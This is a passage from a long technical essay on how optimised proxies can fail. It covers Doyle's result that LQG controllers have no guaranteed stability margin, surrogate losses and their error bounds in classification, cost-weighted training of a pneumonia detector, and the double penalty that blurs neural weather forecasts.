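The guarantee is also limited to errors in the strength and timing of the control input, and other numbers in the model can be wrong too. Zhang and Fu (1996), in *A Revisit to the Gain and Phase Margins of Linear-Quadratic Regulators*, gave examples in which an LQR tolerates only very small changes in the system it controls. They thought this happens in most practical systems, because engineers cannot freely choose which state variables to measure. They proposed a new controller as a remedy, but according to Holmberg, in *Comments on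 "A Revisit to the Gain and Phase Margins of Linear Quadratic Regulators"*, it does not stabilise even the system it was meant for.

### What happens when the controller has to estimate

LQR requires the system's whole state, meaning every quantity that affects what happens next. The reactor's state is a single temperature, but most machines have more than one state variable. MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors*, a set of course notes, describes a magnetic levitation experiment in which sensors measure only two of the three state variables.

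The standard way to fill the gap is a Kalman filter, which runs a copy of the model alongside the real system and corrects it whenever a measurement differs from the prediction. If the noise is Gaussian, meaning it follows a bell curve, feeding the filter's estimates into the LQR rule gives the smallest possible average cost. Engineers call this combination LQG, for linear quadratic Gaussian.

LQG control did badly in early trials on realistic problems. Safonov and Fan describe a classified design study in which an LQG controller made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. Another study, for the F-8C Crusader aircraft, concluded that engineers needed "common sense pragmatic techniques" to modify designs based on pure theory. Rosenbrock and McMorran had already argued in *Good, bad, or optimal?* (1971) that optimal control with a quadratic cost is usually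 not feasible for an industrial plant, and can have serious defects where it is feasible.

The question of what margin LQG guarantees was still open when Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, settled it. His abstract reads, in full, "There are none." He proved it with a system that has two state variables, one input and one noisy measurement:

$$x_1' = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad x_2' = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v$$

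Here *w*, a random disturbance of intensity *σ*, pushes both variables at once, and *v* is measurement noise of intensity 1. The cost is the long-run average of *q*(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² + *u*². The optimal controller multiplies the sum of the two estimated variables by −*f*, where *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*). The optimal filter corrects each estimate by *d* times the gap between the measured and predicted *y*, where *d* = 2 + √(4 + *σ*).

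Now suppose the input acts on the system with *m* times its intended strength, while the filter's model still has *m* = 1. Doyle worked out the polynomial whose roots determine stability and found that only its last two coefficients depend on *m*. Both have to be positive:

$$1 + (1-m)\,df > 0, \qquad d + f - 4 + 2(m-1)\,df > 0$$

The first condition requires *m* to be less than 1 + 1/(*df*), and the second requires it to be greater than 1 − (*d* + *f* − 4)/(2*df*). As *q* and *σ* grow, so do *d* and *f*, and both limits approach 1. If the controller could measure both variables, the same system with the same cost would be stable for any *m* above 2/*f*.

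| *q* and *σ* | Both variables measured: stable for any strength above | Variables estimated: unstable at a strength of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 105.6% |
| 100 | 16% | 100.67% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 100.01% |

In the last row, the optimal controller becomes unstable if the actuator (the device that applies the input) is one part in ten thousand stronger than in the model. Choosing *q* and *σ* to raise the upper limit doesn't help much, because *df* is always at least 16 and the limit is therefore at most 106.25%.

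The filter causes the trouble because it contains a model of the actuator. When the real actuator is too strong, the system departs from the filter's prediction, and the filter corrects its estimates as if noise had caused the gap. That correction is proportional to *d*, and the controller then multiplies the estimates by *f*, so the product *df* appears in both conditions.

Doyle noted that engineers had often put less weight on control effort, or assumed stronger disturbances, as informal ways to make a design less sensitive. In his example, both changes shrink the margin. He concluded that LQG designers have to test the margin of each design, as their predecessors always had.

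### Repairing the design by making it less optimal

A counterexample disproves a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often LQG controllers are fragile. *Allowable parameter variations and robustness recovery in LQG regulators* reports that LQG's guaranteed bounds on parameter changes are often small, but can match those of LQR under some conditions.

In Doyle's own system, the stability margin depends heavily on the noise model. Suppose the designer keeps *q* = 1 but designs the filter as if the disturbance entered only through *x*₂, where the control acts, with an intensity of a million. The actuator can then be six times as strong as intended before the system becomes unstable. If the real disturbance still pushes both variables, this filter is no longer optimal, and its estimates are worse on average. The designer has accepted a worse result on the cost function in exchange for a stability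 margin that the cost function doesn't include. Doyle suggested using invented noise of this kind at the end of his note, and engineers developed the idea into a method called loop transfer recovery.

That method can also fail. *About the loss of robustness of the LQG/LTR compensator* (Ursu and Toader, 2026) reproduces results for an active suspension, whose controllers must cope with changes in the mass it carries.

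| Controller | Tolerated increase in mass | Tolerated decrease in mass |
|---|---|---|
| LQR, state measured | 382% | 100% |
| LQG | 3.31% | 100% |
| LQG with loop transfer recovery | 523% | 0% |

Recovery removed the suspension's weakness to added mass, but the suspension no longer tolerates any reduction in mass. Ursu and Toader advise engineers to establish which parameters are uncertain, and by how much, before using the method.

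### Writing the model's errors into the problem

Robust control makes that information part of the design problem. Slides from the University of Minnesota describe a common form, in which the engineer starts with a nominal model, sets a bound on its error at each frequency, and requires the controller to work for every system within the bound. Some versions treat the design as a game in which one player picks the most harmful disturbance and the other picks the control. Safonov and Fan trace this approach to a 1967 paper in which Medanic applied game theory to controllers that tolerate uncertainty. Mageirou and Ho built a fuller theory on those results in 1977, and others independently rediscovered it ten years later.

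Suppose that *q* = 3 for the reactor, and that the engineer believes *a* is 1 but concedes that it could be as high as 2.5. The ordinary optimum is a gain of 3. Minimising the worst-case cost requires raising the gain to 2.5 + √(2.5² + 3), or about 5.54.

| Gain | Cost if *a* = 1 | Cost if *a* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.00 | 12.00 |
| 5.54 | 3.71 | 5.54 |

The robust controller's cost is 24% higher if the model is right and less than half as high if *a* is 2.5. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely the bad case is, which the worst-case rule leaves out. The bound of 2.5 is also a judgement. A more cautious engineer might raise it to 10, which would give a gain of about 20 and use more cooling effort every day.

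*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023) describes robust controllers as provably robust but overly conservative in practice. Engineers have devised mixed methods that balance average and worst-case performance, but the resulting controllers are often hard to compute. A March 2026 talk, *Introduction to Online Nonstochastic Control*, presents a newer approach that makes no assumption about how the disturbances are distributed. The controller learns as it runs, and the aim is low regret compared with the best controller, in hindsight, from a class that the designer still has to choose.

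All these methods still optimise something. The robust gain of 5.54 passes Kalman's test, since it is the ordinary optimum for *a* = 1 and *q* = 19.6. Robust control changed the criterion to include something engineers had learned to care about, and most of that work came after the submarine and aircraft studies had gone wrong.

### What is optimal control good for?

In his lecture post *Maximum Principles* (2026), Ben Recht of Berkeley describes optimal control as a change in the designer's job. The engineer looks for a problem that a computer can solve and that is "close enough to what you really want", rather than choosing a simple rule and tuning its numbers, as with a traditional controller. Recht compares this to reward shaping in reinforcement learning, where the designer adjusts the reward until the system behaves well.

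On this account *q* is a tuning knob, and the engineer need not believe that it measures anything. This is a sensible way to use it because, as Recht points out in a second post, *At least it's an ethos?* (2026), someone tuning several linked controllers would probably rather adjust a few cost weights than dozens of separate gains. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, list other advantages of LQG, such as handling systems with many inputs and outputs and showing the limits of achievable performance. They also mention its use in the space programme and aircraft design, where good models are often available. Doyle's result matters least when the model is good.

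Recht is much more doubtful about optimal control as a general theory of decision-making. Exact solutions exist for linear systems with quadratic costs and for small problems with few states and actions. Beyond these, engineers rely on approximations and can't be sure they are solving the problem they wrote down. Measurement uncertainty makes the problems harder still. They range from ones that computer scientists believe no efficient method can solve to ones that no algorithm can solve. He adds that a designer whose goal is literally to minimise cost will get "cheap, fragile garbage", and that real robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes.

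A theorem guarantees the gain margins when the controller measures the whole state, so he goes too far in calling them "a bit of a mathematical illusion". Not every LQG design becomes exceptionally fragile either, as the version of Doyle's system with the altered filter shows. But his advice to rely on testing is sound, and it agrees with Doyle's.

### Optima found by trial

Kalman and Doyle could prove that their controllers were optimal because they had equations for the whole system. Builders of learning systems often call a setting optimal when it only scored best among the several they tried. Jessica Hullman objects to this in *There is no empirical optimal*, an April 2025 blog post. Hullman would reserve the word for idealised processes, where one can say what would happen if the study were repeated many times. A statistician may call an estimation method optimal in that sense, but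 should not use the word for the fit that the method produces from one sample.

Suppose a team tests 20 settings of a model, each on a fresh set of 100 cases, and every setting is truly 80% accurate. Chance alone will give the best setting a score of about 87%. If the team repeats the test, a different setting will probably win, again with about 87%. The "optimal" setting is no better than the other 19, and its score overstates how accurate it will be in use.

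One commenter on the post replied that "optimal" always depends on context, and that what matters is whether the data represent the population and the predictions are accurate enough. That is a fair test of whether a system is usable, and a team can apply it without claiming the system is optimal. Another commenter, who had worked on supply chains and manufacturing schedules, recalled that finding a nearly optimal plan was often orders of magnitude faster than proving one optimal. Those teams also ran simulations to check that their plans were robust.

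Under Hullman's rule, the team could not call its lucky setting optimal. Doyle's controller could still be called optimal, because it is optimal for an exactly specified process. But with *q* and *σ* at 100, the controller becomes unstable if the real actuator is 1% stronger than specified.

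## When does minimising a substitute loss also reduce the errors that matter?

The proxy that theorists understand best is the surrogate loss used to train systems that sort cases into two classes. The builders of these systems usually want few mistakes, but they train on a surrogate because an error count gives gradient descent no slope to follow. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) shows which surrogate losses lead to the lowest possible error rate when minimised, and how many extra errors can remain when training stops short of the minimum. The guarantee assumes that the system can represent any rule and that all mistakes are equally serious, and few real systems meet both conditions.

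### Three substitutes for the error count

Minimising the number of errors on the training data can also be NP-hard, according to Rigollet and Li's MIT lecture notes, *Mathematics of Machine Learning* (2015). This means that computer scientists know of no efficient method that always works, and doubt that one exists. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) treats such hardness as the normal case. The usual remedy is to minimise a convex cost instead, one whose graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. If no small step lowers a convex cost, the search has reached the lowest value.

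Suppose the system gives each case a score *f(x)* and predicts class +1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise. The margin *α* is the score multiplied by the true class, so it is positive when the prediction is right and large when the system is right by a wide margin. Three common surrogate losses depend only on *α*:

$$\text{hinge: } \max(0,\,1-\alpha) \qquad \text{logistic: } \log_2(1+e^{-\alpha}) \qquad \text{exponential: } e^{-\alpha}$$

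| Margin | Error count | Hinge | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 3.07 | 7.39 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1.89 | 2.72 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Support vector machines use the hinge loss and logistic regression uses the logistic loss. AdaBoost, which combines many weak rules into a strong one, uses the exponential loss. If the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, all three losses are convex in the weights. A neural network's score is not a weighted sum of its inputs, so its training problem is not convex, but the loss still has a nonzero slope at every wrong answer.

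None of the three losses is ever below the error count, so a system with an average surrogate loss of 0.05 makes mistakes on at most 5% of cases. That bound is enough when the loss is this low, but further theory is needed when some mistakes are unavoidable. If 70% of a group of identical-looking cases belong to class +1, the best possible rule is wrong 30% of the time, but the lowest possible average exponential loss is 0.92, which only guarantees an error rate of at most 92%. The builder still needs to know whether a system that reaches 0.92 assigns the group to class +1.

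### The slope at zero

Let *η* be the share of a group that belongs to class +1, and let *φ* be the surrogate loss. A score of *α* for the group has an average loss of

$$\eta\,\varphi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\varphi(-\alpha)$$

Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated if, whenever the probability *η* that an input's label is positive is not one half, any score that is zero or has the wrong sign leaves the average loss for that input above its minimum. They proved that a convex loss is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there.

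This works because the average loss has slope (2*η* − 1)*φ'*(0) at a score of zero. If most of the group belongs to class +1 and *φ'*(0) is negative, the slope is negative, so raising the score slightly above zero reduces the loss. Because the loss is convex, its minimum must lie above zero. All three losses in the table pass the test. The hinge loss has a corner, but it is at a margin of 1, so the loss is still differentiable at zero.

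A corner in the loss at zero does harm. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to *e*^−2*α* for margins *α* up to zero and *e*^−*α* above it. This loss is convex, always falling and never below the error count, but its slope jumps from −2 to −1 at zero. For any group with between one-third and two-thirds of its cases in class +1, the score with the lowest average loss is exactly zero. A 40% group and a 60% group therefore get the same score, and the system can't tell them apart even after perfect training on unlimited data.

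### From surrogate loss to error rate

Calibration describes what happens at the minimum of the substitute loss, which training rarely reaches. To see what happens near the minimum, take a group with 90% of its cases in class +1. The score that minimises the exponential loss is about 1.1, which gives an average loss of 0.6, while any negative score gives an average loss of at least 1. Predicting class −1 for this group therefore raises its error rate by 0.8, from 10% to 90%, and its average loss by at least 0.4.

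In general, if the wrong side has *θ* more errors than the right side, choosing it raises the surrogate loss by at least *ψ*(*θ*). For two of the losses,

$$\psi_{\text{hinge}}(\theta)=\theta, \qquad \psi_{\text{exp}}(\theta)=1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$$

Averaging over all the groups gives the main theorem of Bartlett and colleagues:

$$\psi\big(R(f)-R^{*}\big) \;\le\; R_\varphi(f)-R_\varphi^{*}$$

*R*(*f*) is the system's error rate and *R\** is the lowest error rate of any rule, so *R*(*f*) − *R\** is the excess error. The right-hand side is the excess surrogate loss, defined in the same way.

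Suppose training stops with an excess surrogate loss of 0.1. For the hinge loss, the excess error is at most 0.1. For the exponential loss, 1 − √(1 − *θ*²) is at most 0.1, where *θ* is the excess error, so *θ*² is at most 0.19 and *θ* is at most 0.44. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) gives the formula behind the logistic column below.

| Excess surrogate loss | Excess error at most: hinge | Logistic | Exponential |
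|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.037 | 0.045 |

To guarantee at most one extra mistake per hundred cases, a builder has to bring the hinge loss within 0.01 of its minimum or, if using the exponential loss, bring that within 0.00005 of its minimum.

Bartlett and colleagues also proved that these bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions. Suppose 72% of cases belong to class +1 and nothing distinguishes one case from another. A system that gives every case a score just below zero is wrong 72% of the time, when 28% is possible. Its exponential loss is about 1 and the minimum is about 0.9, so a builder watching the loss might think training was nearly done. Its hinge loss is also about 1, but the minimum is 0.56, so the gap is much easier to notice.

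Few real problems are this unfavourable. If every case is at least 90% likely to belong to one class or the other, a bound in Zhong's thesis limits the excess error to twice the excess exponential loss, as long as the excess loss is no more than 0.4. An excess loss of 0.01 then allows an excess error of at most 0.02 instead of 0.14.

The hinge loss has the better bound because it is straight near zero, while the other two are curved. But its corner slows gradient methods. In *Linear-Core Surrogates*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) built a loss that is a straight line for margins between −1 and 1 and bends smoothly outside that range, so it has the hinge loss's bound without the corner. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with some labels deliberately corrupted, their loss beat the usual logistic-type loss by 2.6%. They attribute the gain to the constant slope near the boundary between classes,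 which makes training less sensitive to wrong labels. The result therefore doesn't show that a better bound alone makes a better classifier.

A surrogate loss can also have an advantage over the error count that is unrelated to computing time. Bartlett and colleagues point out that minimising a suitable surrogate can guarantee a limit on errors in new cases even when the feasible set is so rich that minimising the error count gives no such guarantee. The surrogate takes account of the width of the margins, which the error count ignores.

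### When the feasible set is too small

These bounds compare a system with the best rule of any kind, but a builder can choose only from the feasible set. For example, a spam filter might multiply the number of links in a message by a single weight and flag the message if the result is positive. Suppose the training data contain nine spam messages with one link each and one honest newsletter with ten links. Any positive weight flags every message and makes one mistake, while any negative weight flags none and makes nine.

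| Weight | Mistakes | Total hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 9 | **9.9** |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 11.0 |

The filter with nine mistakes has the smallest hinge loss. The newsletter has ten links, so changing the weight moves its score ten times as much as the score of a spam message. Raising the weight slightly above zero therefore adds ten times as much loss on the newsletter as it removes on each of the nine spam messages, and the total loss rises. The same happens with every calibrated convex loss, so switching to the logistic or exponential loss would not help.

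Bartlett's theorem still holds here, but it rules out almost nothing. The average hinge loss is 0.99 and the minimum over all rules is zero, so the theorem limits the excess error to 0.99. The actual excess error is 0.9. A slightly larger feasible set would solve the problem. If the filter may also add a constant to the score, it can give one-link messages a score of 1 and the newsletter −1, with no mistakes and no hinge loss.

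### Bounds for the systems a builder has

Anqi Mao, Mehryar Mohri and Yutao Zhong, with several colleagues, have developed bounds for restricted feasible sets. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) gives the motive, which is that the older kind of guarantee provides no information about a set that leaves out some functions. For a feasible set *H*, the new bounds have the form

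$$R(h)-R^{*}_{H}+M_{H} \;\le\; \Gamma\big(R_\varphi(h)-R^{*}_{\varphi,H}+M_{\varphi,H}\big)$$

The starred quantities are now the lowest values within *H*. *Γ* is an increasing function that converts surrogate loss into errors, with *Γ*(0) = 0. Each new term *M* is a minimizability gap, which is the difference between the lowest average loss that a single system in *H* can achieve and the lowest the builder could achieve by picking a different system from *H* for each input.

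In the spam example, a weight of 1 gives zero hinge loss on the spam, and a weight of −0.1 gives zero on the newsletter. Choosing a separate weight for each message would therefore bring the loss to zero, whereas the best single weight leaves an average of 0.99 per message. The gap is 0.99 for the hinge loss and 0.1 for the error count. After perfect training, the bound limits the filter's error rate to 0.89 above that of the best filter in the set, and the true difference is 0.8. The bound shows that this excess error is due entirely to the feasible set, not to unfinished training.

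For many feasible sets, the new inequality is the old one rearranged. This happens whenever the set can give any single input any score, as the one-weight filter can, because the best loss for each input is then the same as without the restriction. The new bounds are more informative when scores are limited. Zhong considers linear scores whose constant term is at most *B* in size. With the hinge loss and *B* = 0.5, a surrogate excess of 0.1, including the gap, allows an excess error of up to 0.2, because an input of all zeros can never get a score larger than 0.5 in size. He derives similar formulas for neural networks with one hidden layer.

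*Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) notes that the gap disappears when the best system in the set does as well as the best of all possible systems. Zhong, however, says a builder can't hope to estimate or minimise the gap, because it depends on the unknown distribution of cases. Calibration is also not always the right property to look for when the set of systems is restricted. Zhong cites experiments by Long and Servedio in which losses matched to the feasible set, but not calibrated in the older sense, performed much better than a calibrated one.

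A surrogate that works for ordinary errors can fail for another target, such as the adversarial error count, which treats a prediction as wrong if a small change to the input could make it wrong. Zhong shows that for most feasible sets in use, convex losses adapted to this target have no useful bound of this kind.

Ranking is another such target. Developers often train language models on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, using a logistic loss on the difference between the two scores. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove that no useful worst-case bound links this loss to the share of misranked pairs. Their proof uses a single pair of answers so similar that every model in the feasible set scores them within, say, 0.01 of each other. A model that scores them equally, which counts as a misranking, has a loss of 0.693 (using natural logarithms). A model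 that ranks them correctly has an error rate of zero instead of 100%, but its loss is still at least 0.688.

Mohri and Zhong go further in their abstract, claiming that training the loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. That can't be literally true, since every misranked pair has a loss of at least 0.693. Their theorem concerns the excess over the best available loss. The pairs in the proof are also near-synonyms, which users would hardly mind seeing in the wrong order. Their remedy allows for this by requiring the two scores to differ by a set amount, which is smaller when the answers are close in meaning. In their experiments, a model trained this way won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons of generated text.

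### Mistakes that cost different amounts

So far every mistake has counted equally. For the bank with the fraud filter, a missed fraud costs 500 and a false alarm costs 5. If a transaction has probability *p* of being fraudulent, letting it through has an expected cost of 500*p*, and flagging it has an expected cost of 5(1 − *p*). Flagging is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{5}{505} \approx 0.0099$$

or about 1%. A transaction with a 3% chance of fraud costs 15 on average if the bank lets it through and 4.85 if the bank flags it, so the bank should flag it even though it is probably honest. At this bank, 10 transactions in 1,000 are fraudulent, which is just above the threshold. With no information about individual transactions, flagging all of them would cost 4,950 and flagging none would cost 5,000.

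The bank can use this threshold only if its system estimates probabilities. The logistic and exponential losses allow this because the best score is ln(*η*/(1 − *η*)) for the logistic loss and half of that for the exponential. A 1% threshold corresponds to a logistic score of about −4.6 or an exponential score of about −2.3. With the hinge loss, the best score is −1 for every group with less than a 50% chance of fraud, so a transaction with a 3% chance of fraud gets the same score as one with a 0.1% chance. The hinge loss has the best bound when all mistakes cost the same, but it discards the probability information the bank needs when costs differ.

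The alternative is to include the costs in training by counting each fraud 100 times. In a group where 3% of transactions are fraudulent, the frauds then outweigh the honest transactions by 300 to 97, and minimising any calibrated loss gives the group a positive score. Bartlett's theorem applies to the reweighted data. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) also proves a bound for a surrogate loss with unequal costs over a restricted feasible set, which it describes as the first of its kind.

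If the system can represent any rule and training finds the minimum, both methods lead to the same decisions. If it can represent only some rules, the best training weights may differ from the real costs. Suppose, in the one-weight spam filter, that the two kinds of mistake are equally bad but the builder counts each spam message twice in the loss. Raising the filter's weight above zero then reduces the loss by 18 units for every 10 it adds, so training settles on a weight of 1 and the filter makes one mistake instead of nine.

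### Loss weights in a pneumonia detector

In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) tested on a real medical task whether the weights given to different mistakes in training should match how much those mistakes matter. They started from an earlier system for reading chest X-rays, whose builders had weighted missed pneumonia about 100 times as heavily as a false alarm. If a learning algorithm picks the best of a fixed set of things it could learn, no other training loss will serve a user better than the loss they care about.

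Their data were 112,120 chest X-rays, about 1.3% of them labelled as showing pneumonia. They used a neural network with 121 layers, which an earlier round of training on everyday photographs had prepared for the task. The training loss was a weighted logistic loss:

$$L_\beta(a,y) = -\beta\,y\ln a-(1-\beta)(1-y)\ln(1-a)$$

Here *y* is 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise, and *a* is the network's confidence that the patient has pneumonia. They trained with *β* at 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, so that pneumonia cases counted about 2.3, 9 and 99 times as much as the others. To reduce the effect of chance in training, they scored each image by averaging the scores of 96 networks that had not trained on it.

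A heavy weight inflates the confidence score. With *β* at 0.99, an X-ray with a 1% chance of pneumonia should get a score of 0.5, and one with a 5% chance should get 0.84. Caplin and colleagues found that the actual scores followed this pattern closely, so they could convert the scores back into probabilities. They could then adjust the predictions from one training weight for another and see which set was more informative. The table gives the average losses, multiplied by 100.

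| Weight used to judge | Trained at 0.7 | Trained at 0.9 | Trained at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | **3.750** | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| 0.9 | **3.349** | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| 0.99 | **1.365** | 1.366 | 1.370 |

The networks trained at 0.7 did best in every row. Even a hospital that considered a missed pneumonia 99 times as bad as a false alarm would have had a lower loss with these networks than with the ones trained using its own weighting.

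The differences are small, below 0.4% in every row, but unlikely to be due to chance. Caplin and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that matching weights are best (*p* = 0.0014, after a conservative correction for multiple comparisons). However, they compared losses and did not count how many more pneumonia cases a doctor would catch. They conclude that weights closer to equal are better for almost any reasonable objective, which is too broad a conclusion for a study of three weights, one type of network and one collection of X-rays.

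Their explanation is that the algorithm behaves as if learning had a cost, and stops when further learning would reduce the given loss by less than that cost. Training code often does use the loss to decide when to stop or slow down. The evidence for this account is weaker than the evidence against matching weights. The full results fit it, but only 53% of random resamples of the data did. A simpler reason may also contribute, which is the small number of pneumonia images. At a weight of 0.99, these roughly 1,400 images carry more than half of the total weight, compared with about 3% at 0.7, so chance features of those images can have a large effect on training.

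For the bank, the finding suggests training with mild weights, converting the scores into probabilities and then applying the 1% threshold. This works only if the low probabilities are accurate. If the system assigns a 0.8% probability of fraud to a group of transactions of which 2% are fraudulent, the bank will let them through at an average cost of 10 each, when flagging them would have cost an average of 4.90. Caplin and colleagues got reliable probabilities by averaging many networks, and they cite evidence that single deep networks tend to be overconfident.

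## What happens when a convenient quantity stands in for the outcome?

The theory of surrogate losses assumes that the data record the right quantity and that there is an agreed way to count mistakes. In real systems, either assumption can fail. Weather models learn from records of the weather itself, but the usual penalty on their errors led them to blur storms. Modellers could fix this by changing the penalty. Software that American hospitals used to find their sickest patients predicted medical spending instead of sickness. A different penalty would not have solved that problem, because even a perfect forecast of spending would have ranked patients in the wrong order.

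### A storm that may hit either of two towns

Suppose a storm will bring 10 mm of rain to either town A or town B, with equal probability, and none to the other. A forecaster has to give one rainfall figure for each town, and the cost is the sum of the two squared errors.

| Forecast | Cost if the storm hits A | Cost if it hits B | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm at A, none at B | 0 | 200 | 100 |
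| 5 mm at both | 50 | 50 | **50** |
| No rain at either | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on either town A or town B, with equal probability. The best forecast by squared error is 5 mm at both towns, which will not happen. Forecasting the storm at the wrong town gives a squared error of 200, because the forecast is penalised once for missing the rain at one town and again for predicting rain at the other. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Because of it, a forecaster who places the storm correctly half the time scores no better than one who never forecasts a storm.

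The blurred forecast is still useful for some purposes. It is the mean, as the best squared-error prediction always is, so the manager of a reservoir that collects water from both towns would correctly expect 10 mm in total. But a flood office relying on this forecast and issuing warnings at 8 mm would never issue one.

Absolute error does not solve the problem. With two towns, all three forecasts have an expected error of 10. If the storm could hit any of three towns, forecasting no rain anywhere has the lowest expected error, at 10. Forecasting the full storm at one town, or a third of it at each, gives an expected error of 13.3.

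Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, work out how much blurring squared error encourages. Suppose the real weather varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1, the forecast varies with a standard deviation of *σ*, and the correlation between them is *ρ*. The expected squared error is then

$$\sigma^2 + 1 - 2\rho\sigma$$

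which is smallest when *σ* = *ρ*. A forecast with a correlation of 0.5 therefore scores best at half the strength of real weather. Its expected error is 0.75 at half strength and 1 at full strength, and a forecaster who always predicts the average also gets 1.

Minimising average squared error weakens small features the most, because they are harder to place. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives a formula for a wave-shaped feature of amplitude *A*. If a forecast misplaces the feature by a fraction *f* of a wavelength, the average squared error is *A*²(1 − cos 2π*f*), while leaving the feature out gives an error of *A*²/2. A displacement of 50 km is a quarter of a wavelength for a storm system with a wavelength of 200 km, so forecasting that system at full strength gives twice the squared error of leaving it out. For a planetary wave 8,000 km long, the same displacement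 gives a squared error about 1,300 times smaller than for the storm system. The paper gives a figure of 1,600 because it uses an approximation that is accurate only for smaller displacements.

### How early neural forecasts blurred the weather

In 2023, three neural networks called GraphCast, FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather matched or beat the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts in forecasts up to ten days ahead. GraphCast, from DeepMind, takes the weather at two moments and predicts about 86 million numbers describing the weather six hours later. It makes longer forecasts by taking its own predictions as input. DeepMind trained it on squared error, and its forecasts came out too smooth. When Subich and colleagues used it to forecast winter storm Eunice of February 2022 three and a half days ahead, it predicted too weak a storm.

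As a coarser version of GraphCast trained, the strength of its temperature patterns with a wavelength of about 400 km soon settled close to their correlation with the real weather, as the formula predicts. The network smoothed the patterns early on and sharpened them only as it learned to predict them. When training moved on to forecasts of up to three days, the smoothing increased with the length of the forecast.

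*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) describes an early attempt to avoid the double penalty. The researchers used the errors of the European Centre's model to estimate which scales of weather a forecast could still predict at each lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). They then removed the finer scales from the squared error. The squared error no longer favoured blurring small features or making them realistic, so the researchers added another cost term to match the overall strength of small-scale variation. Their model also contains conventional physics equations, so, as Subich and colleagues point out, it is unclear which of these features kept its forecasts sharp.

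### Scoring several forecasts together

A forecaster who can issue several forecasts at once does not have to choose between a blurred storm and a gamble on one town. One forecast can put the storm at A and another can put it at B. Meteorologists call such a set an ensemble, and a builder who wants to train a model to produce one needs a cost for the whole set. A common choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For forecasts *x*₁ to *x_N* and an observed value *x*, *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) gives it as

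$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}|x_i-x| \;-\; \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|$$

The first term is the average distance between the forecasts and the observation. The second lowers the score when the forecasts differ from one another. Without it, the best ensemble would be *N* copies of a single forecast. When *N* is 1, the second term is zero and the score is the absolute error.

An ensemble in which one forecast puts the storm at A and the other puts it at B scores 2.5 at each town, or 5 in total. Two copies of the 5 mm forecast score 10, and two copies of a forecast that puts the storm at A score 10 on average. Training on the CRPS therefore favours sharp forecasts that differ from each other. For a single quantity the score is also strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities.

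Many builders have since adopted it. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) lists AIFS-CRPS, FGN, FourCastNet 3 and Huracan among the global models trained this way. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports no observable blurring in a 60-day forecast. The builders judged this by eye, from one member of one ensemble with one starting date. This shows that the model can avoid blurring, but not how accurate it is.

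The CRPS has its own weakness, because it scores each place separately. An ensemble in which one forecast has 10 mm falling on both towns and the other has no rain also scores 5, since each town still has an even chance of rain. But it predicts a total of either 20 mm or nothing, and the true total is always 10 mm. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) warns that an ensemble can be accurate at every point but inconsistent as a whole.

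A score for the whole map can distinguish the two ensembles. If we treat each forecast as a point with two coordinates, one for each town, and replace the differences in the formula with straight-line distances, the realistic ensemble scores about 3.5 and the impossible one about 6.5. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* compares models trained on different scores to test whether those trained on a whole-map score can match the large-scale skill of those trained on the CRPS.

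Weather models can still produce consistent maps when training scores each place separately. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes a model that creates its ensemble by adding random noise to the network's parameters. Each draw of noise affects the whole map, which may make it hard for the network to vary the rain in one place independently of the rain in another.

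Small changes to the formula can also let a model score well with bad forecasts. Many builders use a "fair" version of the CRPS, which replaces 2*N*² with 2*N*(*N* − 1) to correct a bias in small ensembles. Suppose nine of ten forecasts match the observed rainfall exactly and the tenth is 1,000 mm too high. The fair score is zero, the same as if all ten were right, while the original formula gives 10. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* describes this flaw and another team's proposed remedy of training on a mixture of the two versions.

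### Keeping a single forecast sharp

Subich and colleagues argue that producing a good ensemble and producing a sharp forecast are separate problems. A physics-based model produces a plausible atmosphere every time it runs, without an ensemble. They therefore looked for a cost that would keep a single neural forecast sharp, and began by splitting the squared error in two:

$$\sigma^2+1-2\rho\sigma = (\sigma-1)^2 + 2\sigma(1-\rho)$$

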